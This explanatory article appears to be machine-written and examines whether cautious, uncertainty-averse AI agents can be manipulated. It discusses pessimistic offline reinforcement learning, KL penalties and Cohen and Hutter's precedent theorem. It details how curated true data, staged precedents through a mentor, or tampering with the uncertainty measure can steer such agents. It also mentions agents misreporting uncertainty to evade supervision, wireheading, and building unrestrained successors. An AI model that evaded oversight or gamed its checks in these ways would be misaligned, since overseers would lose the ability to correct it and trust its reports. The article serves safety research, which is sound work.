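# Can uncertainty-averse AI systems be manipulated by controlling what they find familiar?

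## How AI systems are built to avoid what they are unsure of

An uncertainty-averse AI system, or cautious agent, prefers actions and situations for which its own uncertainty estimate is low, other things equal. Engineers build in this preference to make the system's choices more reliable. For example, a program that recommends drug doses from old hospital records has no evidence about doses that no doctor ever gave, so it may badly overestimate or underestimate their benefit. If it picks the dose with the highest predicted benefit, it will tend to pick one whose benefit it has overestimated. Lowering the scores of poorly known doses removes much of that error. AI safety researchers are interested in the same mechanism because it keeps a capable system close to behaviour that somebody has already seen.

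If a system favours what is familiar, a person who controls what becomes familiar may also be able to control what the system does. Familiarity here means how well a situation is covered by what the system has seen, as the system itself measures it. The preference might even favour actions that make the system's surroundings or its own instruments easier to predict, whether or not this helps with the task. How plausible either of these is depends on what exactly the system measures and how it uses the resulting number.

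### Ignorance, chance, surprise and risk

Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, so more data could remove it, whereas aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance in the world and remains however much data is collected. The thesis *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) illustrates the difference with a gambler who must choose among several roulette wheels without knowing how any of them works. The gambler's ignorance of each wheel's probabilities is epistemic, since watching the wheel for long enough would remove it. The aleatoric uncertainty is about the next spin, which would still be unpredictable.

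Whether uncertainty counts as aleatoric (due to chance) or epistemic (due to missing knowledge) depends on the model. A coin toss normally counts as pure chance, but someone who knew the coin's full physical state could predict the toss better than chance, so uncertainty that looked aleatoric becomes epistemic (*Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs*, 2025). *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) calls the distinction a decision about where to stop refining the model, rather than a property of the world. For a cautious agent, that decision determines which noise counts against an action.

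Surprise differs from epistemic uncertainty. It measures how improbable an observation is under the agent's current model, usually as the negative logarithm of its probability. After an agent has watched ten thousand tosses of a fair coin, it has almost no epistemic uncertainty left about the coin, but each toss still produces one bit of surprise. Surprise can also be low when epistemic uncertainty is high. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), a study of language models trained on random rewards, notes that low entropy (probability concentrated on a few continuations) shows only that a model's own text is predictable to it, not whether the text is right. An agent that avoids surprise will always avoid the fair coin, while an agent that avoids epistemic uncertainty will accept it after enough tosses, so an argument about one agent does not necessarily apply to the other.

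Aversion to uncertainty also differs from ordinary risk aversion. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) describes a risk-averse system as one that would take $40 for sure over an even chance of $100 or nothing, although the gamble is worth $50 on average. The system prefers the $40 because extra money is worth less to it the more it has. The odds are known, so more data would not change its choice. Aversion to uncertainty concerns unknown odds. In a thought experiment that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961, one urn holds equal numbers of red and black balls and another holds an unknown mixture. Many people prefer to bet on the known urn whichever colour wins the prize. An uncertainty-averse agent may therefore change its choice when only the evidence changes, while a purely risk-averse agent does so only if the odds or payoffs change.

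### A penalty on estimated value

The simplest cautious design subtracts a penalty from the estimated value of each action. It belongs to offline reinforcement learning, in which a system learns a policy (a rule for choosing an action in each situation) from a fixed set of recorded experience, without trying new actions. If the records of an action show an average reward r and there are n of them, then

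score = r − c/√n

where c is a constant that the designer sets. The square root is there because the typical error of an average over n noisy records shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The score is thus a deliberately low estimate of the action's true value, and researchers call choosing by such an estimate pessimism.

Take c = 1 and three actions.

| Action | Average reward | Records | Penalty | Score |
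|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| B | 0.5 | 100 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| C | 0.45 | 25 | 0.2 | 0.25 |

The agent picks B, although A looks best. It can't tell whether this is wise, because A's four records could easily average 0.8 by luck, or they could be a fair sample of an excellent action.

Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, show why designers accept the trade-off. Suppose one action is worth 1 and another 0, and the data hold only one record of the worse action. A rule that picks the highest average will lose at least 0.075 on average, however many records there are of the better action, because the single record of the worse one sometimes comes out high by luck. The penalty helps because an action with a single record gets the largest penalty that any recorded action can have. For rewards whose noise has a variance of one,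 they recommend c = √(2 log(4k/δ)), where k is the number of actions and δ is the probability of failure the designer will tolerate. With three actions and δ at 5 percent, this gives about 3.3, so c = 1 is mild by their standard. With c at 3.3, the choice in the table would still be B.

The agent's choice depends on the constant c, which sets the penalty's weight. In the example, the agent picks A when c is below 0.75 and B when it is above. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues, 2021), an early statement of the rule for offline data, describes the two extremes. With no penalty, the agent picks the action with the best average. As the penalty's weight grows without limit, the agent picks whichever action has the most records, regardless of what that action earns, so an extremely cautious agent imitates the most common behaviour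 in its data.

The mathematical guarantee depends on the data in the same way. The number of records the rule needs grows in proportion to 1/p, where p is the share of records that come from the truly best action. For the same assurance, the rule needs fifty times as many records if one in a hundred shows the best action as it does if half do. Chen and colleagues explain the rule's success by saying that it in effect "trusts" the preference of the dataset. Trusting it is reasonable when competent people collected the data, and the proof assumes that the data were recorded honestly.

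In tasks with many steps, the penalty applies at every step, so an action's value is its immediate reward, plus the discounted value of the situations the data suggest it leads to, minus the penalty. The low value of a poorly recorded situation therefore lowers the value of every action that leads there, and the agent avoids paths towards unfamiliar situations as well as the situations themselves. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Misra and colleagues, 2023) uses the term "survival instinct" for this tendency to stay within the recorded data over the long run, and proves that many standard offline algorithms have it.

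### The worst case over plausible models

Another design keeps a whole set of models of the world, all of them compatible with the data, and looks for the policy that does best under the least favourable one:

choose the policy π that maximises the minimum, over all plausible models m, of J(π, m)

where J(π, m) is the total reward that policy π would earn if model m were true. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, an introduction to a field that has been active since the mid-2000s, connects such problems to games between two players. The agent picks a policy and an imaginary opponent picks the model that hurts it most.

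For the three actions above, this is equivalent to the penalty. If the plausible models are all those in which each action's true average lies within 1/√n of its observed average, the worst-case averages are 0.3 for A, 0.4 for B and 0.25 for C, and the agent picks B again. The designs differ in larger problems, where it matters which unknowns can take their worst values together. *Robust Regularized Policy Iteration under Transition Uncertainty* (2026), which presents a recent offline method of this type, warns that the agent can become far too conservative if the set of models lets every situation take its own worst case independently.

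No practical system can list every plausible model, so a common substitute is to train several models on the same data and measure how much their predictions differ. Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, using a toy problem with two slot-machine arms. The data covered only one arm, which paid out half the time. The models' predictions differed roughly ten times as much for the unseen arm as for the seen one. An agent with a large enough penalty on this disagreement always chose the seen arm, even in tests where the unseen arm paid more. A Bayesian agent, which averages over the plausible models instead of assuming the worst, briefly tried the unseen arm and then settled on the better of the two. It did slightly worse than the cautious agent when the unseen arm paid less and clearly better when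 it paid more.

Ni and colleagues write that most offline algorithms are conservative in one of these ways, but their results suggest that they need not be. Across 33 benchmark datasets, their Bayesian method performed about as well as the leading conservative methods and set new records on seven. So caution can reduce performance, and designers of offline systems have a serious alternative to it.

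### A penalty for straying from a reference policy

Language models mostly get their caution from a different source. After a model has learned to imitate text, developers often train it further by reinforcement learning, rewarding the responses that score well. To stop it from drifting too far, they subtract a penalty for departing from a reference policy, usually the model as it stood before this stage:

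objective = average reward − β × KL(new policy, reference policy)

KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence. To calculate it, one samples responses from the new model, takes the logarithm of how many times more probable each response is under the new model than under the reference, and averages the results. The divergence is zero when the two models agree, and it grows as the new model produces text that the reference would rarely have produced. The number β sets how heavily this divergence is penalized.

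The policy that maximises this objective gives each response its probability under the reference multiplied by e^(reward/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) starts from this formula. Suppose the reference gives a plain answer a probability of 99 percent and an odd answer 1 percent, and the odd answer scores one point higher. With β = 1, the odd answer's probability rises only to about 2.7 percent. With β = 0.1, it rises above 99 percent. If the reference had given the odd answer one chance in a million, even β = 0.1 would raise it only to about 2 percent. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, observes that if the reference gives an answer zero probability, no reward can raise it.

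Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, call this penalty ubiquitous in the reinforcement learning of language models. They say it is meant to limit degraded language, over-exploitation of the reward, and loss of earlier skills. Its strength varies a good deal. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek includes the penalty in the training objective for its openly released model, but its report, *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), found that a weak penalty, or none, can give better results in mathematics. So not every current language model is strongly tied to its reference.

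This penalty also fits the definition of caution least well, because it measures distance from an earlier model and does not directly measure ignorance. That earlier model, called the reference policy, can assign high probability to wrong answers, and the system is not penalized for staying close to it. Some developers therefore add a second penalty when several reward models (learned models that score outputs in place of a human judge) give conflicting scores.

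### Stopping or asking above a threshold

A system can also do nothing, fall back on a safe default or hand over to a person whenever its uncertainty estimate exceeds a threshold, and act normally otherwise. Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* builds a research agenda on this rule. Plaut argues that no training set can cover everything a deployed system will meet and that constant supervision does not scale, so the system itself should flag the cases that need a supervisor. The agenda includes work from 2025 by Bonagiri and colleagues on language-model agents that quit in risky situations. Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter had earlier designed a theoretical agent that combines the worst-case rule with asking a mentor.

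The agenda's main experiment, which Czempin and colleagues published in 2026, uses a video game called CoinRun. In training, the coin is always at the right end of the level, and the agent learns to collect it about 95 percent of the time. When the experimenters move the coin elsewhere, the agent jumps over it and runs to the right-hand wall. They then let the agent ask for help, and once it asks, a mentor plays the rest of the level. Asking whenever the probability of the agent's favoured move fell below a threshold worked moderately well. Asking at random on each step also worked moderately well, because an agent that wanders for a long time is likely to ask eventually. More elaborate detectors of unfamiliar situations, including one based on several models, hardly registered that the coin had moved, and they did no better than choosing at random which levels to ask about.

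### The estimate and the ignorance

In all four designs, the agent responds to an uncertainty estimate computed by software and has no other measure of what it does not know. The estimate may be based on a count of records, a spread of predictions, a ratio of probabilities or the probability of a favoured move. Relying on the estimate matters for manipulation because, in each design, the estimated uncertainty tends to fall as knowledge grows but can also fall when knowledge has not grown.

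Suppose a clerical error stores each of A's four records twice. The count is now eight, the penalty drops from 0.5 to about 0.35, and A's score rises to about 0.45. The agent switches from B to A, even though the duplicate records contain no new information about A.

Even estimates made in good faith can differ widely about the same state of knowledge. *Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, considers a case in which only two candidate models remain, each certain and each contradicting the other. Epistemic uncertainty is then at its maximum by a measure based on disagreement, but near zero by measures based on how many candidates are left. No estimate of this kind registers ignorance about whether the model has the right variables, which *The frame problem in quantitative practice* treats as a separate category, ontological uncertainty. According to Hahami and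 colleagues, a penalty on a language model's rewards is useful only if the measured variance tracks true epistemic uncertainty.

Three things can change so as to lower the estimate: the data, the measurement and the world.

Ordinary learning changes the data a system learns from, and the uncertainty estimate then falls because the system has become less ignorant. Poisoning also changes the data, by adding, altering, repeating or deleting records, and the doubled records of A show that a small change can be enough. It doesn't require false records, since a one-sided selection of true ones gives the agent good knowledge of some actions and none of others. Li and colleagues caution that a pessimistic agent can go wrong even with the correct reward if the bias in the data runs against the user's intention.

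Changing the measurement means altering how the system turns its records into a number, without altering the records themselves. Suppose the counting software files A and B under one heading but still averages them separately. A is then credited with 104 records, and its score jumps to about 0.7. An outsider might cause this by exploiting a flaw in the counter. If the agent causes it, it is a form of wireheading, which means raising the measured score by interfering with the measurement instead of doing the task. Plaut acknowledges that asking for help has a related weakness, because a misaligned agent would probably misreport its uncertainty to avoid supervision.

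Environment shaping means changing the surroundings to fit the model while the model stays the same. For example, a warehouse robot's records might all come from empty, well-lit aisles. If somebody bars people from the aisles, the robot will meet only situations that its records cover, and its uncertainty estimate will stay low. That estimate may be accurate. The robot's predictions hold because the warehouse has become simpler, so a check that compares predictions with outcomes would find nothing wrong. Whether the change is harmless depends on what people wanted the warehouse for.

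There are three positions on these possibilities. The first is that caution protects an agent from manipulation, because an agent that keeps to well-understood actions gives an attacker little to exploit. It will also seldom tamper with its data or instruments, since tampering is unfamiliar. The second, opposing position is that caution lets whoever controls the data control the agent, because they can decide what it will do by choosing what to record. The third is that the danger comes from the agent itself, because a capable system that does better when its uncertainty estimate is low will simplify its surroundings to keep that estimate low.

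## The case that caution protects an agent from manipulation

Someone who wants to misuse an AI agent often needs it to do something new, such as paying an account it has never paid or opening a valve that has always stayed shut. An uncertainty-averse agent is reluctant to do this because it has no experience of what follows. Its designers don't need to list the forbidden acts, which helps because any such list would have gaps and an attacker would look for them. A disaster that nobody thought to list has usually never happened, so an agent that avoids unprecedented events will avoid it.

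*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) turned this argument into a mathematical design for an idealised agent that assumes the worst and sometimes defers to a mentor. The paper's first author, michaelcohen (2020), explained it less formally in a forum post with the same title. Rohin Shah, who was summarising the work for an AI alignment newsletter, commented on the post that its main point is underrated. He thought that avoiding an existential catastrophe in some sense only requires that AI systems don't take wild, high-impact actions in new situations, and that risk aversion is one way to get systems like that.

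### How the pessimistic agent chooses

The agent starts with a countable set of world-models, each a complete hypothesis about the environment. Given the history so far and the agent's next action, each model assigns a probability to every possible observation and reward. Each model also has a prior weight, and the weights sum to one. After every step, the agent multiplies each model's weight by the probability that model assigned to the actual observation and reward, then rescales the weights to sum to one again. These updated weights are the posterior.

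The agent then ranks the models by posterior weight and adds them to a top set, starting with the highest, until their combined weight exceeds β, a fraction between 0 and 1 that the designer chooses. It applies the previous section's worst-case rule to this set, picking the policy with the best worst-case performance across these models.

Suppose there are four models and two plans, with values on a scale from 0 to 1.

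| World-model | Posterior weight | Value of familiar plan | Value of new plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.08 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0 |

The new plan is better on average, at about 0.79 against 0.59 for the familiar plan. With β = 0.85, the top set contains only models 1 and 2, and the agent picks the new plan because its worst case is 0.8. With β = 0.95, the top set also includes model 3. The new plan's worst case drops to 0.1, below the familiar plan's 0.5, so the agent stays with the familiar plan.

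An agent like this explores very little, so Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor, which may be a person or a policy already known to be safe. The agent also keeps posterior weights over models of how the mentor behaves. At each step it draws one world-model and one mentor-model at random, in proportion to their weights, and calculates what the mentor would earn in that world. If the result exceeds the agent's worst-case value plus random positive noise, the mentor chooses the next action. The mentor also chooses whenever the agent's worst-case value is zero. If the mentor would earn 0.9, the agent's worst-case value is 0.5 and the noise is uniform between 0 and 2, the agent defers with 20 percent probability.

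Cohen and Hutter proved that the agent's probability of deferring to its mentor tends to zero over time, and that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would.

### The theorem on precedent

Their safety result concerns an event E, which can be any yes-or-no property of the history up to and including the latest action, as long as a program can check it within a set computing budget. The example in Cohen's post is "Everyone is probably about to be dead". The designers need an upper limit on how hard E is to compute, but they don't need to know how to define E.

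Cohen and Hutter call the result the Probably Respecting Precedent theorem. If E has never happened, then with probability at least

1 − (1 − β) / (c_E w(μ))

the agent will never be the one to make it happen for the first time, however long it runs. If E does happen, the mentor will have chosen the action. Here μ is the true environment and w(μ) is its prior weight. The constant c_E compares μ with an invented model, μ_E, that behaves exactly like μ until E happens and then gives zero reward for ever. It is the prior weight of μ_E divided by that of μ, so the product c_E w(μ) is simply the prior weight of μ_E.

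The proof depends on keeping μ_E in the top set. Until E happens, μ and μ_E make identical predictions, so no observation can change the ratio of their weights. The probability that the true model's weight ever falls to one hundredth of its starting value is at most 1 percent, and similar bounds hold for other fractions. As long as μ_E has a weight above 1 − β, it must be in the top set, because the models left out have a combined weight below 1 − β. Any action that causes E then has a worst-case value of zero. The agent picks something else if any other plan has a positive worst-case value, and otherwise it defers.

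Suppose μ_E has a prior weight of 0.01 and β is 0.9999. The weight would have to fall a hundredfold, to 0.0001, before μ_E could drop out of the top set, so the probability of failure is at most 1 percent. With β = 0.99 the bound is 100 percent, which guarantees nothing. If the prior weight of μ_E were one in a million, β would have to be 0.99999999 to keep the bound at 1 percent. Complicated events usually have low prior weights, so the agent needs more pessimism to avoid them.

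The proof also gives a strong reason to expect resistance to manipulation. Suppose a fraudster sends the agent forged invoices and references to persuade it to pay a new account. The true model and μ_E differ only in what happens after the payment, so they give these messages the same probability, and no message can make μ_E less probable relative to the true model. The theorem already covers deception, because the fraudster is part of the true environment. An elaborate deceiver may still weaken the bound somewhat, because a prior that favours simple models gives a low weight to an environment that contains one.

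Cohen and Hutter derive two corollaries. The first, which they title "Change is useless", is that causing an unprecedented event E has no value to the agent by its own worst-case measure, even as a means to something else. An attacker therefore can't make E attractive by presenting it as a step towards a larger reward. This corollary has the same probability bound as the theorem. The second is that, as β approaches 1, the agent becomes almost certain never to take an action that the mentor would never take, provided a program can check this within the computing budget.

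The agent doesn't just copy its mentor. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the mentor chooses between heads and tails by tossing a fair coin. Heads gives a reward of 1 and tails gives a reward of 1/2. Whatever the value of β, the agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time.

Cohen and Hutter also suggest, more tentatively, that pessimism discourages wireheading. An agent might have one hypothesis that its reward depends on how satisfied the operators are, and another that it depends on which keys somebody presses on a certain keyboard. Seizing the keyboard would bring high reward under the keyboard hypothesis and low reward under the other. If both hypotheses are in the top set, the agent leaves the keyboard alone. Cohen and Hutter offer this argument only as informal motivation.

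### Staging a precedent

The guarantee covers only events that have never happened. Under μ_E, the reward after E is certain to be zero. If E happens even once and a positive reward follows, the posterior weight of μ_E drops to zero, and no later update can raise it. This is true whether or not somebody staged the event.

A manipulator's obvious route is through the mentor, because the theorem exempts the mentor's actions. A fraudster who can't persuade the agent to pay a new account may be able to persuade a human mentor to pay one a small sum. If that goes well, the agent has a precedent for payments to new accounts.

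An outsider may not need to persuade anyone. Let E be "the log shows that the valve has been open", and suppose that an intruder opens the valve. Whatever the agent does next, the history will contain E, so every plan has a worst-case value of zero and the agent defers. The mentor takes an ordinary step, and the positive reward that follows refutes μ_E. The theorem still holds, because the mentor chose the action. But the intruder has removed a protection by making the agent observe E, and has also decided when the mentor had to act.

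When Cohen and Hutter argue from the theorem to safety, they explicitly assume a mentor whom people trust not to cause the catastrophe. *Bayesian Decision Making around Experts* (2025) examines a Bayesian agent that learns from an expert it wrongly believes is acting optimally. If the expert sometimes errs, the agent only learns more slowly, but an adversarial expert can steer its beliefs. Cohen and Hutter's agent is less exposed to this error because it doesn't assume that its mentor is optimal. It learns about the world from observations and rewards, so a corrupted mentor would influence it mainly by choosing which actions to try.

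Some attacks don't require the attacker to make an action familiar first. If the agent has often paid a certain supplier, the theorem doesn't address whether a fraudster at that supplier can get it to pay again.

### How far narrower events help

A defender of the agent can reply that a precedent for E is not a precedent for every event that resembles E. After a payment of $10 to a new account, a payment of more than $10,000 to a new account is still unprecedented. This narrower event has its own protective model, which the small payment does not affect.

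The reply is correct, but protection is weaker for narrower events. If the prior halves a model's weight for each extra bit of description, and a narrower event takes ten more bits to describe, its protective model has about a thousandth of the weight. To keep the 1 percent bound from the example above, the designer would need to raise β from 0.9999 to 0.9999999.

A successor to the 2020 agent lets us calculate how repetition weakens the protection. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, describe an agent whose real rewards lie between 0 and 1 but whose prior also allows for a huge loss, −L. Long experience of good rewards makes the agent confident that it won't suffer the loss in familiar settings, but it can't rule out the loss in a new one. It maximises expected reward in the ordinary way, except that it hands control to a mentor when its predicted value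 falls to −1 or below. It also hands over at random times, less and less often, to learn. With L = 999, a 0.2 percent probability that the loss begins now and lasts for ever is enough to trigger the handover.

Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent's own policy can cause E for the nth time only if

n × log²(n + 1) > L × 2^(−K(E) − C)

where the logarithm is to base 2, K(E) is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises E, and C is a fixed constant. If the right-hand side is 1,000, the guarantee covers the first 36 occurrences and lapses at the 37th. So a single staged precedent does not end the protection, but a few dozen might.

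The older agent keeps a similar protection after E first happens, because "E for the second time" is an event that has not happened yet. If the weight of its protective model shrinks at the rate in Ebtekar and Cohen's formula, the 1 percent bound from the earlier example becomes about 5 percent for a second occurrence and 33 percent for a fifth. By the tenth, the bound exceeds 100 percent, so it no longer guarantees anything. The agent may still avoid E at that point if its remaining models predict a poor result.

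No setting of L or β can protect every narrower event. Any action is unprecedented under a detailed enough description, if only because nobody has taken it at that exact moment, so an agent that avoided everything unprecedented in this sense would never act. Ebtekar and Cohen measure the novelty of a moment by the probability that a random program, reading the history as it unfolds, would stop exactly there. These probabilities add up to less than one over the whole history, so only a limited number of moments can be novel enough to guarantee a handover.

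The narrower-event reply therefore works best when a simple boundary separates the harmful case from the staged ones. "A payment of more than $10,000" is a short description, and no number of $10 payments creates a precedent for it. An attacker would do better to stage precedents that differ from the intended harm only in a way that is hard to specify, such as whether the person who requested the payment was entitled to it.

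### From the ideal agent to a real one

The theorem assumes that the true environment is among the agent's world-models. Cohen and Hutter can make this assumption mild by including every model that a computer could in principle run, but then nobody can compute the posterior. Cohen's post describes the agent as "definitely not tractable", and the 2026 successor is not computable either. Any working version would have to use a learned approximation.

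*Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (Suwandi, 2026) studies which properties of an ideal predictor a learned approximation preserves. The approximation's errors can be small on average yet concentrated on rare histories. Suppose an observation occurs once in a thousand training episodes, and the ideal predictor is then sure of what comes next while the learned one gives it even odds. The average training error is a thousandth of a bit, but after the rare observation the learned value estimate is off by half the full range. This is a problem for the argument that caution protects an agent, because unprecedented events come after histories that training rarely or never contained.

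Suwandi offers a partial remedy. If the designer knows a limit on the error in the agent's predicted value, the agent can defer whenever its estimate comes within that limit of the threshold. It will then make every handover that the ideal agent would have made, along with some unnecessary ones. No such limit is available for a history that training never produced.

Matching the ideal agent's handovers also doesn't guarantee safety. In one of Suwandi's examples, there are two equally likely worlds, and each of two actions succeeds in only one of them. The ideal agent is indifferent and takes the first action because of a tie-breaking rule. The learned agent very slightly overrates the second action and takes it. Neither agent defers, yet in the first world the ideal agent never fails and the learned agent always does. The example depends on an exact tie, and the learned agent does better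 in the second world, so it doesn't show that approximations are usually unsafe. But it shows that checking when an agent asks for help isn't enough to establish that the agent behaves safely the rest of the time.

Even a perfect version of the agent might be of limited use. Cohen writes that it is unclear how useful the agent would be if it were pessimistic enough for people to be confident in its safety. Shah similarly comments that an agent cautious enough to rule out every catastrophe may always defer. Cohen expects that discouraging the agent from seizing the keyboard would take much less pessimism than the theorem requires to discourage it from killing everyone, but this is an unproven intuition. Ebtekar and Cohen add that their agent treats good and bad novelties alike, so it cannot take some harmless actions. They also warn that it might build a successor without the same restraint,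 which a mentor might be unable to stop.

### Caution in other proposals

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, has proposed a form of conservatism for systems that work roughly like the human brain. Byrnes compares the ideal to a human assistant who stops to ask when torn between two considerations. In Byrnes's account, a plan is always a new combination of familiar pieces, each with its own record of reward. A conservative system would judge the plan by the worst of these records, rather than the average or the best, so any piece with a poor record could block the plan. A manipulator would then have to make every piece of a harmful plan look good to get it accepted.

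Byrnes calls the proposal vague and incomplete, and says designers would still have to find the right threshold and make sure the system did not try to remove the mechanism. The mechanism also responds more to conflict than to novelty. For example, copying a file, attaching it to an email and sending the email may all have excellent track records. The mechanism would then veto emailing a file that should never leave the building only if some part of the plan represented that restriction.

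Yoshua Bengio's proposals apply caution to a system that makes predictions and does not act. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues call this system a Scientist AI in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Its world model generates theories to explain the data, and its inference machine uses them to estimate the probability of an answer. It has no goals of its own. One proposed use is as a guardrail that would estimate the harm another system's proposed action might cause and block the action if the estimate was too high. According to the paper, weighing all the theories that remain plausible prevents the confident mistakes that could turn into catastrophes.

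Bengio's earlier paper, *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), comes closer to Cohen and Hutter's rule. When theories differ on whether an action is harmful, the correct one may be in the minority. The paper therefore bounds the risk by searching for a plausible theory that predicts a high probability of harm. The bound holds only with some probability, and a tighter bound is generally less likely to hold.

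These guardrails still depend on their data, because the data determine which theories stay plausible. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) includes one defence against false information. The system would record statements from most sources as claims, so "the supplier said the valve is safe" would not count as an observation that the valve is safe. This should make it harder to mislead the predictor by repeating a falsehood, but it gives less protection against somebody who chooses which true observations the system receives. Bengio and colleagues believe it would be difficult to select data to make the predictor cause a particular outcome, but they assume nobody has done so and leave such attacks outside their analysis.

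## The case that whoever chooses the data steers a cautious agent

Caution seems to protect an agent less when someone selects its observations to steer it. A cautious agent gives lower ratings to anything its data barely cover, so whoever chooses the coverage (the set of situations and actions that appear in the training data) can in effect tell the agent what to do, even if every record is true.

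*On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) recommends pessimism in healthcare because it favours treatments with scientific evidence. But suppose a drug company pays for hundreds of honest trials of its own drug, and nobody pays for trials of a cheaper rival. A pessimistic system will tend to favour the company's drug even if the rival works better and every result the system learned from is true.

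### Steering with true records

The earlier example of actions A, B and C shows how little dishonesty this requires. With a penalty of 1/√n for n records, the agent picks B. Suppose somebody wants it to pick C, which has the lowest average.

Whoever chooses the data could take action C another 376 times and report every result honestly. C's average should stay close to 0.45, but with 401 records its penalty falls just below 0.05, and its score rises slightly above B's. They could instead delete one record of A and 85 of B, choosing typical records so that the averages stay the same.

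| Data | Score of A (average 0.8) | Score of B (average 0.5) | Score of C (average 0.45) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original: 4, 100 and 25 records | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.25 | B |
| Records of C added: 4, 100 and 401 | 0.30 | 0.40 | just over 0.40 | C |
| Records of A and B deleted: 3, 15 and 25 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.25 | C |

Every record in the table is true. An agent without the penalty would pick A in every row, because it compares only the averages, which don't change.

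The more cautious the agent is, the fewer records of C it takes to steer it. C needs 712 records to be chosen when the penalty's weight c is 0.8, 401 when c is 1, and 139 when c is 3.3, the theoretically recommended value for three actions. An extremely cautious agent would switch to C at 101 records, one more than B has. If c is 0.7 or less, no number of records of C is enough, because A's high average outweighs its small sample.

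Adding true records, however, cannot make this agent pick an action that pays less than 0.4, because B's score stays at 0.4 and an action's score can never exceed its average. Deleting records can, because it lowers the scores of the good actions. If someone deletes every record of A and B, the agent will pick C no matter how badly C pays.

According to *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025), a pessimistic algorithm can compete with any policy that the data cover well, even if they cover little else. This is an advantage over other methods, which need data about every policy, but the guarantee doesn't extend to policies that the data leave out. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a pessimistic policy avoids regions where the data are uninformative, even if their true value might be high. So if a manipulator removes the best policy from the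 data, the guarantee still holds, because the agent will do about as well as the best policy that remains.

### Good behaviour from false rewards

Li and colleagues ran a large experiment that shows how far data coverage can determine behaviour when the reward favours different behaviour. They trained about 16,000 agents on recorded experience, some with the true rewards and others with false ones. For the false rewards, they replaced every recorded reward with zero, a random number between 0 and 1, or the negative of the true reward. They then scored all the agents by the true reward.

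The experiments used five algorithms. Two, ATAC and PSPI, are provably pessimistic. IQL and CQL are popular with practitioners, and the decision transformer has no built-in pessimism.

One task uses the hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that should move forward as fast as possible without falling. Another uses the halfcheetah, a simulated runner whose runs never end early. The table gives ATAC's scores on four datasets, on a scale where an expert gets roughly 100. "Imitation" is a policy that copies the recorded actions.

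| Dataset | Average in the data | Imitation | True reward | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium skill | 44.3 | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Hopper, many different policies | 15.0 | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| Halfcheetah, medium skill | 40.7 | 42.2 | 51.2 | 43.1 | 43.0 | 41.4 |
| Halfcheetah, medium and expert | 64.4 | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |

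In the first row, all three false rewards gave better results than the true one. The agent trained on negated rewards stayed upright for about 998 of a possible 1,000 steps, even though it should have learned to avoid moving forward or to fall over quickly. The runs in its data lasted 457 steps on average.

Li and colleagues attribute this to the survival instinct. They prove that it amounts to approximately solving a different problem from the one the designers wrote down:

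maximise the recorded reward, subject to never leaving the data

The constraint arises, without anyone programming it in, because the agent treats anything outside the data as very bad. In the hopper data, a run stops when the robot falls, and Li and colleagues removed the records of the falls before training on false rewards. A fall therefore takes the agent somewhere it has no data about. Under a negated reward, hopping forward brings a small penalty at every step, but the agent estimates a far larger penalty for the unknown, so it keeps hopping.

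The agent has to look ahead to do this. A policy that copies recorded actions one at a time may copy the steps that led to a fall, since those steps are also in the data. Li and colleagues show the difference in a small grid world where the agent should reach a key and avoid lava. Recording stopped early if the agent touched the lava, but an agent that reached the key could stay there indefinitely. A pessimistic agent found the key with all three false rewards, while an agent trained to imitate the data failed.

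### Positive data bias

Staying within the data helps only if the data are of the right kind. Li and colleagues call the property positive data bias. A dataset has it if every policy that stays within the data, and does nearly as well as possible on the false reward, also does well by the true reward. To estimate its strength, they train an agent on each of the three false rewards and calculate

best possible score / (best possible score − worst of the three scores)

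If the best possible score is 100, the bias is 10 when the worst of the three agents scores 90 and about 1.7 when it scores 40. Data from an optimal policy have an infinite bias, because an agent can stay within the data only by behaving optimally.

The hopper data have a positive bias because bad runs end early, which makes the longest runs the best ones. Similar biases are common wherever people stop a run that is going wrong, as they do in robotics and medicine. The bias can also depend on how the software ends and labels runs. Li and colleagues tested 15 tasks for a simulated robot arm. In the original software every run has the same length, and the data generally have no positive bias. They then changed the software to end a run at success and mark the final state as terminal, which the algorithms treat as a state where the robot can stay forever. After this change, ATAC trained on negated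 rewards inserted a peg in 92 percent of tests, compared with 58 percent for imitation. ATAC did worse than imitation on some other tasks, such as picking objects out of a bin, with both the negated and the true reward.

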